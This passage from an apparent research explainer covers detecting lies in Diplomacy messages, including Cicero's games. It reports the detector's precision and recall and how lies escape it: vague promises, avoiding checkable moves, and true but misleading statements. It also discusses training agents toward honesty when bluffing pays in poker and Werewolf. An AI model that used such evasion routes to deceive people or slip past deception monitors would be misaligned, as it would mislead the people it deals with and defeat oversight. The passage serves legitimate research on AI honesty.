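The researchers tested the system on 1,000 messages from human games. The senders had labelled 80 of these as lies. The system flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. But with only 20 flagged messages, the true precision could be as low as about 0.75. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 directly whether each message was deceptive, it caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages. Fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies, hardly better than flagging at random.

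On a larger set of games from Meta, which includes messages from Cicero, the system flagged 1.4% of messages. Human reviewers compared the flagged promises with the moves that followed and confirmed 73% as deceptive. Nobody labelled the other messages, so the share of deceptive messages the system caught is unknown.

Of the 61 lies that the system missed in the first test, 41 contained no moves it could evaluate. For example, a player might falsely profess loyalty or give a false excuse. Correcting the system's translations by hand raised its recall only to 0.30.

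Its one false alarm was about Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian move. Germany kept the promise, though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it. This shows another limitation, because the three values measure how tempting it would be to cheat, and an honest player can face the same temptation as a dishonest one.

The researchers have not tried the system in live games, so no one knows whether its warnings would make players more honest. Players who knew about it might stop naming moves when they lie. A truthful message could also mislead without making a promise the system can test. For example, France might correctly tell England that Germany is massing fleets, so that England overlooks France's own attack.

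### When honest players lose

Li and colleagues prove that their method leads to honesty under certain conditions. The verifier must be accurate enough, the penalty must outweigh what an agent gains by deceiving, and some honest policy must do at least as well as any other by the task's true standard. Web search meets the last condition because the people who set the task want answers that an agent found by permitted means.

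In many social games, the best policy involves deception. In Kuhn poker, a second player who bluffs at the right rate makes a profit, but one who never bluffs loses money on average to an opponent who adjusts. In Werewolf, a penalty large enough to stop a werewolf from lying would teach it to lose, or to keep quiet and let the villagers draw the wrong conclusion.

When honest play scores lower than deception, the remaining option is to change the game's payoffs. In the signalling game, a weak signaller earns 2 points by bluffing and 1 by retreating, because avoiding an attack is worth 2 points. If avoiding an attack were worth less than 1 point, the signaller would earn more by retreating and would learn to be honest without special training.

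A fine for bluffing could have the same effect. If someone discovered every bluff afterwards, any fine above 1 point would make honesty the better choice. If they discovered only 24% of bluffs, the share of lies that the Diplomacy system caught, the fine would have to exceed 4.2 points, which is more than the maximum of 3 points that a signaller can earn in a round.
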